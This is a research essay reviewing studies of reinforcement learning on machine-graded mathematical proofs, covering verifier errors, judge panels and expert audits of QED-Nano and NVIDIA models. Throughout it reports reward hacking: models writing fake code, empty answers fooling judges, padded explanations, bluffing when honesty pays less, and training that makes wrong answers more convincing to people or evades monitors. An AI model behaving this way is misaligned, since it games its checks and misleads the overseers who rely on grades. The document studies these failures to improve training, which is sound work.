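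*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that under GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeekMath-V2 and QED-Nano, kinds of answer with above-average rewards become more common, as in natural selection. It summarises a verifier by J, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and verifier errors only slow this down. A J of 0.5, for example, roughly doubles the number of steps. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. In a programming task with random errors added to the rewards, the change from learning to unlearning came at J = 0, as predicted.

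The theory assumes that the verifier accepts all wrong answers at the same rate. At the start of the hard problem above, the grader accepts 7.8% of wrong proofs overall. If it accepted every wrong proof with that probability, 65% of the model's proofs would be correct after three rounds, compared with 7% when the errors are concentrated in one persuasive kind. A high J at the start doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the case where the grader accepts 97% of persuasive errors, J begins at 0.85, but correct proofs still eventually lose out to persuasive errors.

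Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on decimal arithmetic, where a program can always compute the right answer. Random verifier errors delayed learning. But when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write fake code with made-up outputs, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off below the normal level. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage well. A verifier that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, although it accepted fewer wrong answers at first.

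Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, drop the assumption that all wrong answers are alike. Their verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and gives all accepted answers the same reward. In the worked example, equal rewards would leave the ratio of correct proofs to persuasive errors unchanged. In a neural network the ratio can change, because an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

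They identify two forces. The first comes from the accepted errors themselves, which contribute more to each update when there are more of them. The second, which they call leakage, occurs when the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely than correct answers. For example, if correct proofs are more polished than rejected ones and persuasive errors are more polished still, learning polish helps the persuasive errors most. Leakage can also have the opposite effect. If avoiding rejected proofs means checking one's algebra, learning to do that could make persuasive errors less likely too.

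In their simulations, the result depended on what share of accepted answers was wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right ending, which the model could copy to pass. The model finished with 99.4% of its answers accepted and 2.2% correct.

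Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record without other information about correctness, because every score and update would have been the same if a different set of accepted answers had been wrong. On the hard problem above, a developer would see acceptance rise from 8% to 62% and could reasonably think the model was learning to solve it.

### Random errors and blind spots

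A grader that accepts 60% of proofs with persuasive errors might have a 40% chance of noticing the fault each time it reads one. Or it might always notice the faults in 40% of these proofs and never notice those in the rest. Reading each proof once gives the same acceptance rate in both cases. If a proof must pass three readings, the rate falls to 22% if the grader misses faults at random, but stays at 60% if it always misses the same ones.

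Grading each proof repeatedly doesn't catch errors that the grader always misses. Suppose a model writes 10,000 proofs for a hard problem, 100 of them correct, and the grader always misses the errors in 1% of the wrong ones. Even if repeated grading rejects all the rest of the wrong proofs and keeps every correct one, 99 wrong proofs pass along with the 100 correct ones. A proof that passes every reading is then about as likely to be wrong as right.

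Using several models as graders helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A panel of ten judges, made from five small language models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each more than 90% accurate on one test, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong about 5% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors were independent. Neither study used proofs.

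The formula's result never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, however many judges there are. At a correlation of 0.5, DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 readings of a proof would count as about two independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that the number describes how much averaging makes a result more stable, and does not predict how often a vote is right. Still, when one model reads a proof 64 times, passing every time is much weaker evidence than passing 64 independent checks.

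### The case for correct proofs

A correct proof is the most dependable way to satisfy a careful reader. Any competent grader should accept it on every reading, including graders that weren't used in training. A persuasive error passes only if the grader misses a particular step, so each extra check that doesn't share that blind spot rejects a larger share of persuasive errors than of correct proofs. If the proofs in the worked example had to pass two independent graders with the same acceptance rates, 90% of correct proofs and 36% of persuasive errors would pass, and correct proofs would overtake persuasive errors on the hard problem after five rounds instead of nine.

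Learning to write correct proofs also helps on more problems than any one trick does. An unjustified "without loss of generality" helps only where a problem looks symmetric, while finding a key idea or checking algebra helps almost everywhere. Some tricks do fool weak judges on any problem, and Gupta and Joshi mention judges that can be led to approve an answer consisting of a single colon. But a grader that reads the proof is harder to fool that way.

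Mathematics also has an advantage over most subjects that people grade, because a reader can check each step and a wrong proof goes wrong at a specific step. Seeing that 2 ≥ 4 is false doesn't take good taste or knowledge of the writer's intentions. When graders miss errors in proofs, it is therefore mostly because they lack skill or attention, and better graders can catch more errors without rejecting more correct proofs.

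Some evidence suggests that models fail to exploit many of the errors that graders accept. In the arithmetic experiments, patterns that were initially rare and associated with wrong answers usually became rarer. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, incomplete software tests accepted wrong programs, but the share of such programs did not grow over 800 training steps.

Finally, developers can retrain the grader on the mistakes it missed. Training on the hard problem produces plenty of them. If the old grader is replaced after three rounds by one that accepts only 5% of the persuasive errors, 60% of the model's proofs are correct one round later and 97% after two.

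This repair does require someone to find the errors first, and it may not last. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining one judge on phrases that had fooled it cut its average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. A fresh search then found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that improving an imperfect monitor helps but leads to repeated rounds of evasion and repair, because further training can also improve a model's ability to evade it. That argument is about AI agents that break safety rules, where one failure could be catastrophic, whereas a wrong lemma usually isn't.

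Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a way to use a cheating detector in training without rewarding the model for evading it. When the detector flags an attempt, the update from that attempt goes into a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In their tests, this also prevented some cheating that the detector had missed, though the models were small and the detectors simple.

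### What decides the outcome

In the simple model, correct proofs eventually outnumber wrong ones if the language model writes at least a few correct proofs and the grader accepts them more often than any kind of wrong proof it writes. Both conditions seem likely to hold for olympiad problems with a good grader. They are less certain for research problems, where the language model may never write a correct proof and the grader may be unable to recognise one.

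Training also has to last long enough. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which stops the shares from changing indefinitely. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) gives the formula for where such training ideally settles. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the acceptance rates are used as rewards, training on the hard problem settles at 96% correct proofs when β is 0.05. When β is 0.2, it settles at 5% correct, 52% plainly wrong and 43% persuasive, and more training would not increase the share of correct proofs.

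Training favours persuasive errors most where correct proofs are rarest, so dropping problems that are too hard for the model removes much of the danger. But developers often rely on a grader to identify these problems. NVIDIA's rule keeps problems that are graded as solved in one to three of four tries. With the grader from the worked example, this rule would keep the hard problem about 28% of the time, even though the model solves it only once in a thousand attempts.

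Reliable outside checks can make training favour correct proofs. In the arithmetic experiments, when a perfect verifier was used on every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step. Moya and colleagues added a correction to their digit-replacement training, based on audits that revealed whether accepted answers were right. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct at the end of training, compared with 2.2% without the correction.

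Unlike those audits, experts reading proofs are not always right. After three rounds on the hard problem, 89% of the accepted proofs are wrong, so an expert who read ten of them would very probably notice errors. On the easier problem, only 7% are wrong, and nearly all of those contain the kind of mistake that readers tend to miss.

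## Does training on graded proofs produce convincing mistakes in practice?

Graded proofs have shown little sign of this problem so far, but few people have looked closely. The most direct evidence comes from an experienced evaluator who read proofs by QED-Nano, the small model trained partly on another model's grades. The evaluator found many mistakes and one proof with a grade that was far too high, but no clear case of reward hacking. In experiments on other tasks, training has produced convincing mistakes, mostly when the grader was weak or when unchecked claims earned reward.

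### Reading QED-Nano's proofs

Qu and colleagues asked a member of the team that built QED-Nano to mark a sample of solutions and compare the marks with those of Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the finished model. This evaluator had graded many proofs by language models before. The published notes cover 14 problems, including all six from the 2025 IMO. For each problem, the evaluator marked one attempt by QED-Nano alone and one by a larger system in which QED-Nano grades and rewrites its own proofs, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does. QED-Nano alone earned 32 of the 98 points, and the larger system earned 55.

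The evaluator and Gemini agreed on most problems. Their one big disagreement was over the larger system's solution to Problem 2 of the IMO, a geometry problem that the system tried to solve with pages of algebra. Gemini gave the solution 7 and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof uses the letter D first for a point and then for the number γ² + Δ², but later treats D² as equal to γ² + Δ². Another formula is wrong, and the proof skips a long calculation on the grounds that it is straightforward.

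Qu and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar approaches to the same problem. That seems right, but the audit can't answer the more important question of whether training on grades made persuasive errors more common. The evaluator compared QED-Nano with the original Qwen model, but not with the version trained only to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. Any change in the mistakes could therefore have come from the imitation.

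In the smaller disagreements, the automatic grading is always too generous. For QED-Nano alone, according to the notes, the grade or the marking scheme behind it was too generous on six of the 14 problems and too strict on none. In most of these cases, a proof worth nothing received a little credit. Graders also overscore weak proofs by models that never trained against them, so this is not much evidence that QED-Nano learned to persuade.

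One of the six is a good example of a convincing mistake. The problem asks for all polynomials P with leading coefficient 1 for which P(x) + P(1/x) is the average of P(x + 1/x) and P(x − 1/x) for every nonzero x. QED-Nano, the trained model, roughly followed the official solution and compared coefficients, but it used a step that fails for polynomials of degree 4, so it missed some of the answers. Gemini gave the proof 6 points and the evaluator gave it 4. The original Qwen model wrote a much weaker proof, testing small examples and guessing the pattern, and got 1 point, but its answer was correct.

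The larger system made a mistake on an inequality that was harder to spot. It applied Jensen's inequality, which requires a function that curves upward, to arctanh on the interval from −1 to 1. To show that arctanh curves upward, it computed the first derivative, 1/(1 − x²), and called it the second derivative. The first derivative is positive on the whole interval, but that shows only that the function increases. The actual second derivative, 2x/(1 − x²)², is negative when x is negative, so arctanh curves downward there. The evaluator gave the proof 0 and noted that "the verifier" had missed the error. "The verifier" probably means QED-Nano checking its own work, since a high mark from Gemini would have been a second big disagreement. QED-Nano alone had scored 6 on the same problem by a different method.

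The original Qwen model's mistakes, which included circular arguments and unjustified simplifications, were easier to spot. This fits the expectation that a better model's remaining mistakes are harder to catch, whether or not training rewards persuasion. The evaluator marked the Qwen model on only five of the problems, where it earned 10 of 35 points and QED-Nano earned 12. Five problems are too few to compare the models, especially because QED-Nano lost 7 points on one of them by repeating the same equation until it ran out of space.

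One evaluator's reading of 14 problems could easily miss a modest effect. The notes compare the systems by name, so the evaluator probably knew which one had written each proof. The evaluator also didn't always judge the proofs independently of the grader. For a long geometry calculation by the larger system, the evaluator decided to "simply trust the LLM judge that it is correct".

The audit also tested Gemini, which was not the grader used in training. GPT-OSS-20B supplied the rewards, so QED-Nano could have learned to make mistakes that GPT-OSS-20B misses. If Gemini catches those mistakes, it would give the proofs low marks and agree with the evaluator, and the comparison would not reveal the problem. A more direct test would be to have GPT-OSS-20B grade the same proofs and see where its marks exceed the evaluator's, but Qu and colleagues do not report one.

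### What QED-Nano's scores suggest

QED-Nano's benchmark scores give some indirect evidence. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs on the first two benchmarks below. IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad-level problems with known final answers, so a polished wrong argument gets no credit there. All scores are percentages.

| | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
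| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, the training grader | 38.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 |

The model trained on grades only during reinforcement learning, which raised its ProofBench score by 11.6 points but left its IMO-ProofBench score almost unchanged. This may be because the marking schemes used in training followed ProofBench's framework. A model trained on thousands of such schemes could learn to set out the intermediate claims that earn marks, which would help more on ProofBench than elsewhere. That would be a mild form of learning what earns marks from the grader, though setting out intermediate claims is also a good way to write a proof.

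The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is harder to explain as persuasion, because the check compares QED-Nano's answer with the known one, and QED-Nano never trained on problems that ask only for an answer. It also outscored its grader, GPT-OSS-20B, on all three benchmarks, so it had not merely learned to match the grader's level.

Part of the gain may come from finishing more answers. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of the model's attempts ran out of space because it had learned to ramble during imitation training, and later training reduced the rambling. But the original Qwen model rarely ran out of space, and the final model beat it by nearly 12 points, so the two stages together clearly improved the model's mathematics. It's hard to say how much each stage contributed.

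A model can give a correct answer with an invalid proof. When human graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* required a valid proof as well as a correct answer, o3's score fell by almost 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 8%. QED-Nano's better answers therefore show that it learned some mathematics from the grades, but not how many of its remaining mistakes are persuasive.

### Choosing the best of several proofs

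If graders preferred persuasive errors to correct proofs, using a grader to choose among proofs would make the chosen ones worse. *The Open Proof Corpus* tests this, with people marking the results. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem in a hard set, then chose the best in several ways. The human graders did not see the lists of possible faults that o4-mini supplied elsewhere in the project, because the lists might have biased them towards its choices.

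Without any selection, 26% of the proofs were correct. This rose to 36% when o4-mini picked a proof it had judged correct or one it had scored highest, and to 47% when it compared the proofs in pairs, as in a chess tournament. The simpler methods stopped improving after about five proofs per problem, while the pairwise methods were still improving at eight.

A grader can therefore favour correct proofs even when the same model wrote them. But 53% of the proofs chosen by the best method were wrong, and each was chosen over seven others. For some of these problems, all eight proofs may have been wrong. Choosing one proof from eight also optimizes for the grade far less strongly than training does.

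Qu and colleagues tested a procedure in which QED-Nano grades and rewrites its own proofs. It raised the model's score on IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 54% but lowered its score on IMO-AnswerBench from 66.3% to 58.3%. The model is instructed to reject solutions that skip details, and Qu and colleagues found that it sometimes replaced a correct but sketchy solution with a wrong one that looked more rigorous. On the same IMO-AnswerBench problems, the procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 61.5% to 69.8%. Neither model was being trained during these tests, so the QED-Nano result shows that favouring the appearance of rigour can reduce accuracy, but not that training does the same.

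### NVIDIA's model before and after training

NVIDIA's olympiad project comes closer to comparing the same model before and after training on grades. Moshkov and colleagues made two specialists from a general-purpose model. One learned by imitating proofs and checks of proofs, and the other by reinforcement learning on a verifier's grades. Each of the three models then worked alone on 30 olympiad-style problems, writing, checking and rewriting proofs until one passed at least 60 checks without a fault or the system ran out of rounds. NVIDIA's jury of three outside models graded the results.

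| | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury's score for the accepted proofs | Jury's score for all 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23 | 145 of 161 | 162 of 210 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 23 | 152 of 161 | 180 of 210 |
| Trained by imitation | 21 | 147 of 147 | 165 of 210 |

The jury's marking took 9 points off the accepted proofs after reinforcement learning, compared with 16 for the original model. If the training had mainly taught the model to write persuasive errors, that loss should have grown. The trained model also became stricter when judging proofs, although the reward covered only proof writing. On a test set of 300 proofs, eight readings by the original model passed 31.6% of the wrong proofs, while eight by the trained model passed 12.4%. The trained model also rejected many more of the correct proofs.

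The jury consists of models, which limits what this can show. At the 2026 IMO, it shared a blind spot with NVIDIA's own verifier. If training had favoured errors that all these models miss, the jury's scores would look just as good. NVIDIA tracked progress during training with another model, GPT-5.5, whose grades rose along with the reward. People marked only the six solutions submitted to the contest and one later attempt at Problem 6.

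That later attempt is mildly reassuring, because searching longer for a proof that the verifier rated highly also produced one that people rated higher. NVIDIA let the system keep running after the contest, and after more than eight hours it found a solution to Problem 6 that its verifier rated above the one it had submitted. The official graders had given the submitted solution 1 point. Independent mathematicians, who didn't see the official marking scheme, gave the new one 4.

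Another NVIDIA model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, learned to write proofs largely by imitation. The expert who read its solutions to the 2025 IMO for Yang and colleagues found some of them too long, with unnecessary steps, leftover traces of working and typos, but these proofs still earned full marks.

### Weak and strong graders outside mathematics

The most similar controlled experiment used medical and science questions instead of proofs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model with marking schemes and GRPO, the same combination QED-Nano used. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies regraded the answers at regular intervals, but their grades did not affect the training.

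The researchers took the marking-scheme items for which an answer had newly earned credit since the previous check, and measured the share of this new credit that all three outside graders rejected. With the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

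QED-Nano's grader, GPT-OSS-20B, was probably closer to the strong graders than the weak ones. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it but didn't train with it. It wrongly gave credit on 5.0% of medical items and 5.7% of science items, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B, while GPT-4o-mini did so on 10.3% and 19.8%. But checking whether an answer mentions a side effect is easier than checking whether a lemma follows, so GPT-OSS-20B may do worse on proofs.

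The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. In about a third of cases, the answer met only part of a requirement. In another third, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied, and in the rest, the answer was on the right topic but not specific enough. Graders make similar mistakes on proofs when they give points for a step the writer has stated but not proved.

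Even with a strong grader, the model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant after training. The outside graders preferred the trained model's answers when they used the marking schemes, but preferred the earlier answers when they graded without them. The schemes never deducted points, so adding more material was usually worthwhile. QED-Nano's schemes have deductions and caps, which should make padding less rewarding.

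Some models that train against other models' grades find much cruder tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on competition mathematics in which training collapsed in five of ten runs after the model found answers that a yes-or-no grader wrongly accepted. Of those answers, 88% were empty. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill its actions with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the grading model. A simple style check stopped this. These are clear cases of reward hacking but not of convincing mistakes, since nobody would mistake an empty answer for a proof.

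### A task where the true score is known

Experts and strong models can both overlook an error. The permission experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoid this problem because a program can calculate the true score.

In these experiments, a set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool someone wants to use and their role. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out exactly which features caused the decision. The true score goes up when the model names those features and down when it names others.

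One lenient checker tested only whether the features the model named were enough to determine the decision, so naming extra features never lowered the score. Over 150 training steps, the model named more and more features, and in one late example it named eight when only three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

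The damage was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models. In ten more runs, training on the lenient checker produced true scores 0.017 to 0.096 lower than training on the true score did, compared with a gap of 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the smaller damage. However, a model that started out better at the task could be harmed more. When the researchers gave one model extra preparation, the gap grew from 0.017 to 0.087. A weak model may not be good enough to exploit a checker's faults, which is a reason for caution about results from small models like QED-Nano.

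Training with a language model as the grader did no measurable harm. The true score reached 0.865, about the same as when training on the true score directly. However, this was a single run, and the grader's task was easy. It only had to list the features named in each explanation, and a formula calculated the grade from that list. A grader of proofs has to decide whether the reasoning is right, which is where graders usually fail.

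### When bluffing pays

A language model that can't finish a proof can admit it or claim success anyway, and models very rarely admit it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a simpler version of this choice in *Honesty Is a Race* and ask when training makes a model bluff.

In one of their tasks, the model receives a short program and labels it correct or buggy. If it chooses "buggy", it must also give an input on which the program fails, and a checker tests that input. If it chooses "correct", it gets the reward without any check, even when the program has a bug.

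Let b be the reward for calling a program correct, r the reward for finding a bug, and p the chance that the model's example of the bug works. Looking for the bug earns an average reward of p × r, so to a first approximation the model should stay honest when p × r is greater than b. One of the researchers' models started with p = 0.735, so if b is 1, r has to be more than about 1.36. The researchers tested this rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the model could say "I don't know" instead of answering. Honesty never collapsed in a run above the threshold.

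Below the threshold, the models usually stopped giving honest answers. But training also made them better at finding valid evidence, which raised p. If p rose quickly enough, honest answers became worthwhile before the model had stopped giving them. Rewarding honest answers too heavily caused a different problem. When p × r was three times b, the two models that checked programs called about half of the correct ones buggy.

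Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. In one of the logic tasks, this classifier could still pick out the right answer after the model's honesty had collapsed. The model still had the information it needed to answer correctly, but its answers no longer reflected it. If this happened with proofs, a model could present an argument as complete while representing internally that the argument had a gap.

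The same reasoning applies to DeepSeekMath-V2's reward. Suppose the model has detected a flaw in its own proof, and the verifier will give the proof 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. If the model claims the proof is perfect, it earns q on average. If it reports the flaw, it earns 0.24 when the verifier catches the flaw and 0.76 when the verifier misses it, for an average of 0.24 × (1 − q) + 0.76 × q. Reporting the flaw therefore earns more only when q is below 0.5, meaning the verifier is more likely than not to catch it. If a persuasive error gets through 60% of the time, claiming the proof is perfect earns 0.60 on average, while reporting the flaw earns about 0.55.

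Whether this matters depends on how often the model detects a flaw that the verifier is likely to miss. DeepSeek has not published how often that happens, but its model could usually identify the errors in its own failed contest proofs.

### Earlier experiments with human readers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make mistakes more convincing to people. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects human judgments of the answers. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The tasks were programming problems and questions about a long passage.

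Training made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. Some of the wrong programs passed the tests the evaluators ran. These results are the clearest demonstration of the effect that might occur with proofs, and nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. But the evaluators had much less time than an expert has with an olympiad proof, and most could not check the work step by step.

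In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models on school mathematics problems, one to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept and the other to write wrong solutions that it would accept. They also kept retraining the verifier on both models' solutions. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the first model's solutions and worse at judging the second's, so training the second model to fool the verifier also made it better at fooling people.

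That result suggests that errors that persuade a verifier can also persuade human readers, so a human audit won't necessarily catch what an automatic grader misses. But the model learned to mislead because the researchers rewarded it for being wrong. When they rewarded correct solutions that were easy to check, people found those solutions easier to judge.

DeepSeek's method resembles half of this game. Its verifier improves as the proof writer does, but no second model searches for wrong proofs that the verifier accepts, so the verifier encounters only the mistakes a model makes while attempting correct proofs. More recent experiments have mostly replaced the human readers with panels of models or exact programs. These are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they can't show whether people would be fooled.

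### How closely each study matches expert-graded proofs

The table lists the studies roughly in order of how informative they are about training on graded proofs. Work on olympiad proofs comes first, followed by experiments in which a model trained on grades for other kinds of writing. Kirchner and colleagues' study comes first in the second group because it used mathematics and human readers.

| Study | What the model wrote | Trained on grades? | Who or what checked the results | What happened |
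|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Olympiad proofs | Yes | One expert, after training | One badly over-marked proof |
| Moshkov and colleagues | Olympiad proofs | Yes | Mostly other models, plus official graders for six proofs | Better scores, with two weak proofs overrated |
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | Olympiad proofs | No, selection only | Experts | More correct proofs |
| Kirchner and colleagues | School mathematics | Yes | People with little time | Misleading solutions when rewarded for them |
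| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical and science answers | Yes | Three strong models | More false credit with a weak grader |
| Wen and colleagues | Reading answers and programs | Yes | People with little time | More convincing wrong answers |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Verdicts on programs and logic puzzles | Yes | Exact checks | Bluffing when it paid better |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Explanations of permissions | Yes | An exact program | Padding with a lenient checker |

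No published study seems to have had experts mark proofs from several stages of the same training run. In such a study, experts would mark proofs from before and after training on grades without knowing which were which, and the researchers would check whether the training grader accepted more of the later wrong proofs than the earlier ones. The study would also need a second group of experts, who hadn't seen the first group's marks, to test whether the later wrong proofs fooled people more often too.

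The grading would be feasible. Researchers would need about 200 wrong proofs from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 10% to 20%. That is a small fraction of what the graders of *The Open Proof Corpus* marked in four weeks.

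## Does training on grades make a mathematics system model people?

A model that learns from grades also learns something about its graders. Some of this knowledge is harmless, such as the fact that olympiad graders accept Jensen's inequality without a proof. But the model could also learn how to make people trust a false claim, which Hubinger hoped a STEM AI would not know.

### Wanting a correct proof and approving of one

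Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which Hubinger cites, distinguishes people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate those preferences. These procedures include approval and judging whether something looks good in the time available. Human models represent the procedures. The essay's example is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. A system that optimizes for predicted approval can produce outcomes that people approve of but don't actually want, which is a case of Goodhart's law.

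People want a proof to be correct, and a reader's verdict is unusually close to a measure of that. A mathematician who has approved a wrong proof will nearly always retract the approval once someone points out the error, whereas two people who disagree about a city's bus routes may never settle the matter. Kumar and Garrabrant mention theorem proving as an example of a task that doesn't depend on people, which is right if a program checks each proof but less so if readers do.

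### Independent audits

The essay's main argument uses a hypothetical case in which engineers ask a very capable AI system to design the mass transit system for a new city. They first run it on made-up data in a closed test environment, then test it on stranger made-up data. Each time, the system produces a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and statistics. The engineers must then decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

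Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the system had produced it without modelling people. A system that models transit well but doesn't model approval has few ways to make a design look good other than making it good. If it also models approval, it may produce a bad design that looks good whenever that is easier to find than a good one. The engineers can't easily catch this, because they check the design with the same human judgment the system has learned to satisfy. The essay compares this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past exams instead of the subject, which raises the student's score but makes it a worse measure of what the student knows.

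The engineers have lost an independent check on the system's outputs. The essay describes this using mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The more the outputs reflect human judgment, the weaker human approval becomes as evidence that they are good.

A made-up example shows how this could affect the marks on a set of proofs. Suppose 80% of a model's proofs are correct, and an expert accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 97% of the proofs the expert accepts are correct. Now suppose a second model is just as good at mathematics but has trained on grades from similar readers, and its remaining mistakes are mostly ones that such readers miss, so the expert accepts 60% of its wrong proofs. Then only 86% of the proofs the expert accepts are correct. The second model would also get better marks, with 88% of its proofs accepted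 instead of 78%.

This doubt applies to DeepSeek's results, because experts supplied the scores behind its training and also marked the finished model's contest proofs. Those marks are still good evidence, but they would be stronger if the model had never learned from such experts. Using different experts helps only if they overlook different errors. The official graders who marked NVIDIA's proofs at the 2026 olympiad presumably had no part in training its model, but they too were mathematicians reading prose and might overlook the same errors. Comparing a final answer with a known one is a more independent check because it needs no reader, but it checks only the answer.

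One reader of the essay replied that having fewer independent audits increases the risk, but that this matters far less than designing the system well. That seems right for proofs, because a better grader during training prevents more errors than a better audit afterwards. But developers still need to find out whether their grader was good enough, and an audit that shares the grader's blind spots will miss the same errors and lead them to conclude that it was.

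### Training and debugging

A system without human models could still end up fooling its auditors. If engineers find a flaw when they test a design, they will change the system and test it again, and they may stop at a version whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. It worries them less than optimization inside training, which is stronger and happens more often.

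QED-Nano illustrates the difference in scale. If its developers had finished eight versions of the model and released the one whose proofs they liked best, that choice would have had eight possible outcomes. A whole-number grade from 0 to 7 has the same number, so one grade can carry as much information about a grader as that choice could about the developers. QED-Nano's training used 1,024 grades in every batch. These amounts of information are upper limits, and most of what the grades carried was presumably about mathematics. Developers who study a model's mistakes and redesign its training also pass on more information than a choice among eight, but only as fast as people can read.

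### Is a verifier a human model?

DeepSeek's verifier closely resembles the essay's example of a learned model that predicts whether people would approve of something. The verifier predicts which of three scores mathematical experts would give a proof.

DeepSeek trained its verifier to match experts' scores, so the best possible verifier by that measure would reproduce the experts' oversights as well as their correct judgments. But reproducing the oversights would raise its agreement with the experts only slightly. If DeepSeek's experts erred about as often as those of *The Open Proof Corpus*, a verifier that judged every proof correctly, with no information about the experts, would agree with an expert about 95% of the time. Learning to predict the experts' oversights could add at most the remaining 5 percentage points, and in practice it would add less, because some oversights are random.

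The scores also reflect human judgment even when nobody has overlooked anything. A remark that Garrabrant made in a later conversation, published in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), suggests a way to separate this judgment from the mathematics. He was discussing a different training method, in which AI systems learn from people who have AI assistants, and thought that it should work about as well if well-intentioned aliens took the people's place. If we apply this idea to grading, the scores that would change with alien graders carry information about people. Alien mathematicians would presumably also reject a proof that requires 2 ≥ 4, but they might not agree that a step is too obvious to need a reason, or that a missing reason lowers a score from 1 to 0.5.

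By the essay's definition, the verifier is a human model, although a narrow one that consists mostly of mathematics. DeepSeek can't remove this model by disconnecting the verifier after training, because the proof writer began as a copy of the verifier. The proof writer therefore started with a predictor of expert approval built in, and the finished system probably still contains much of it. It doesn't follow that the system can manipulate anybody.

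### What a proof writer might learn about people

A model trained on graded proofs could learn about people in at least three ways. These ways differ greatly in how much the grades reward them and in how useful they would be for deception.

| What the model learns | Example | When grades reward it | What it could help the model do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards of proof | Which theorems a solution may cite without proving them | On almost every problem | Write proofs that readers can follow and check |
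| Errors that graders miss | An unjustified appeal to symmetry often passes | When the model can't find a correct proof but can write such an error | Pass off a wrong proof as a right one |
| How people think in general | What makes someone trusting or suspicious | Hardly ever | Deceive people about almost anything |

To get good grades, a model has to learn the standards of proof, which are facts about people because mathematicians decided how much detail a proof needs. A model that didn't know these standards might include a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, or leave out the only difficult step. Knowing them is of little use for deceiving a reader, because a reader who applies them is looking for errors.

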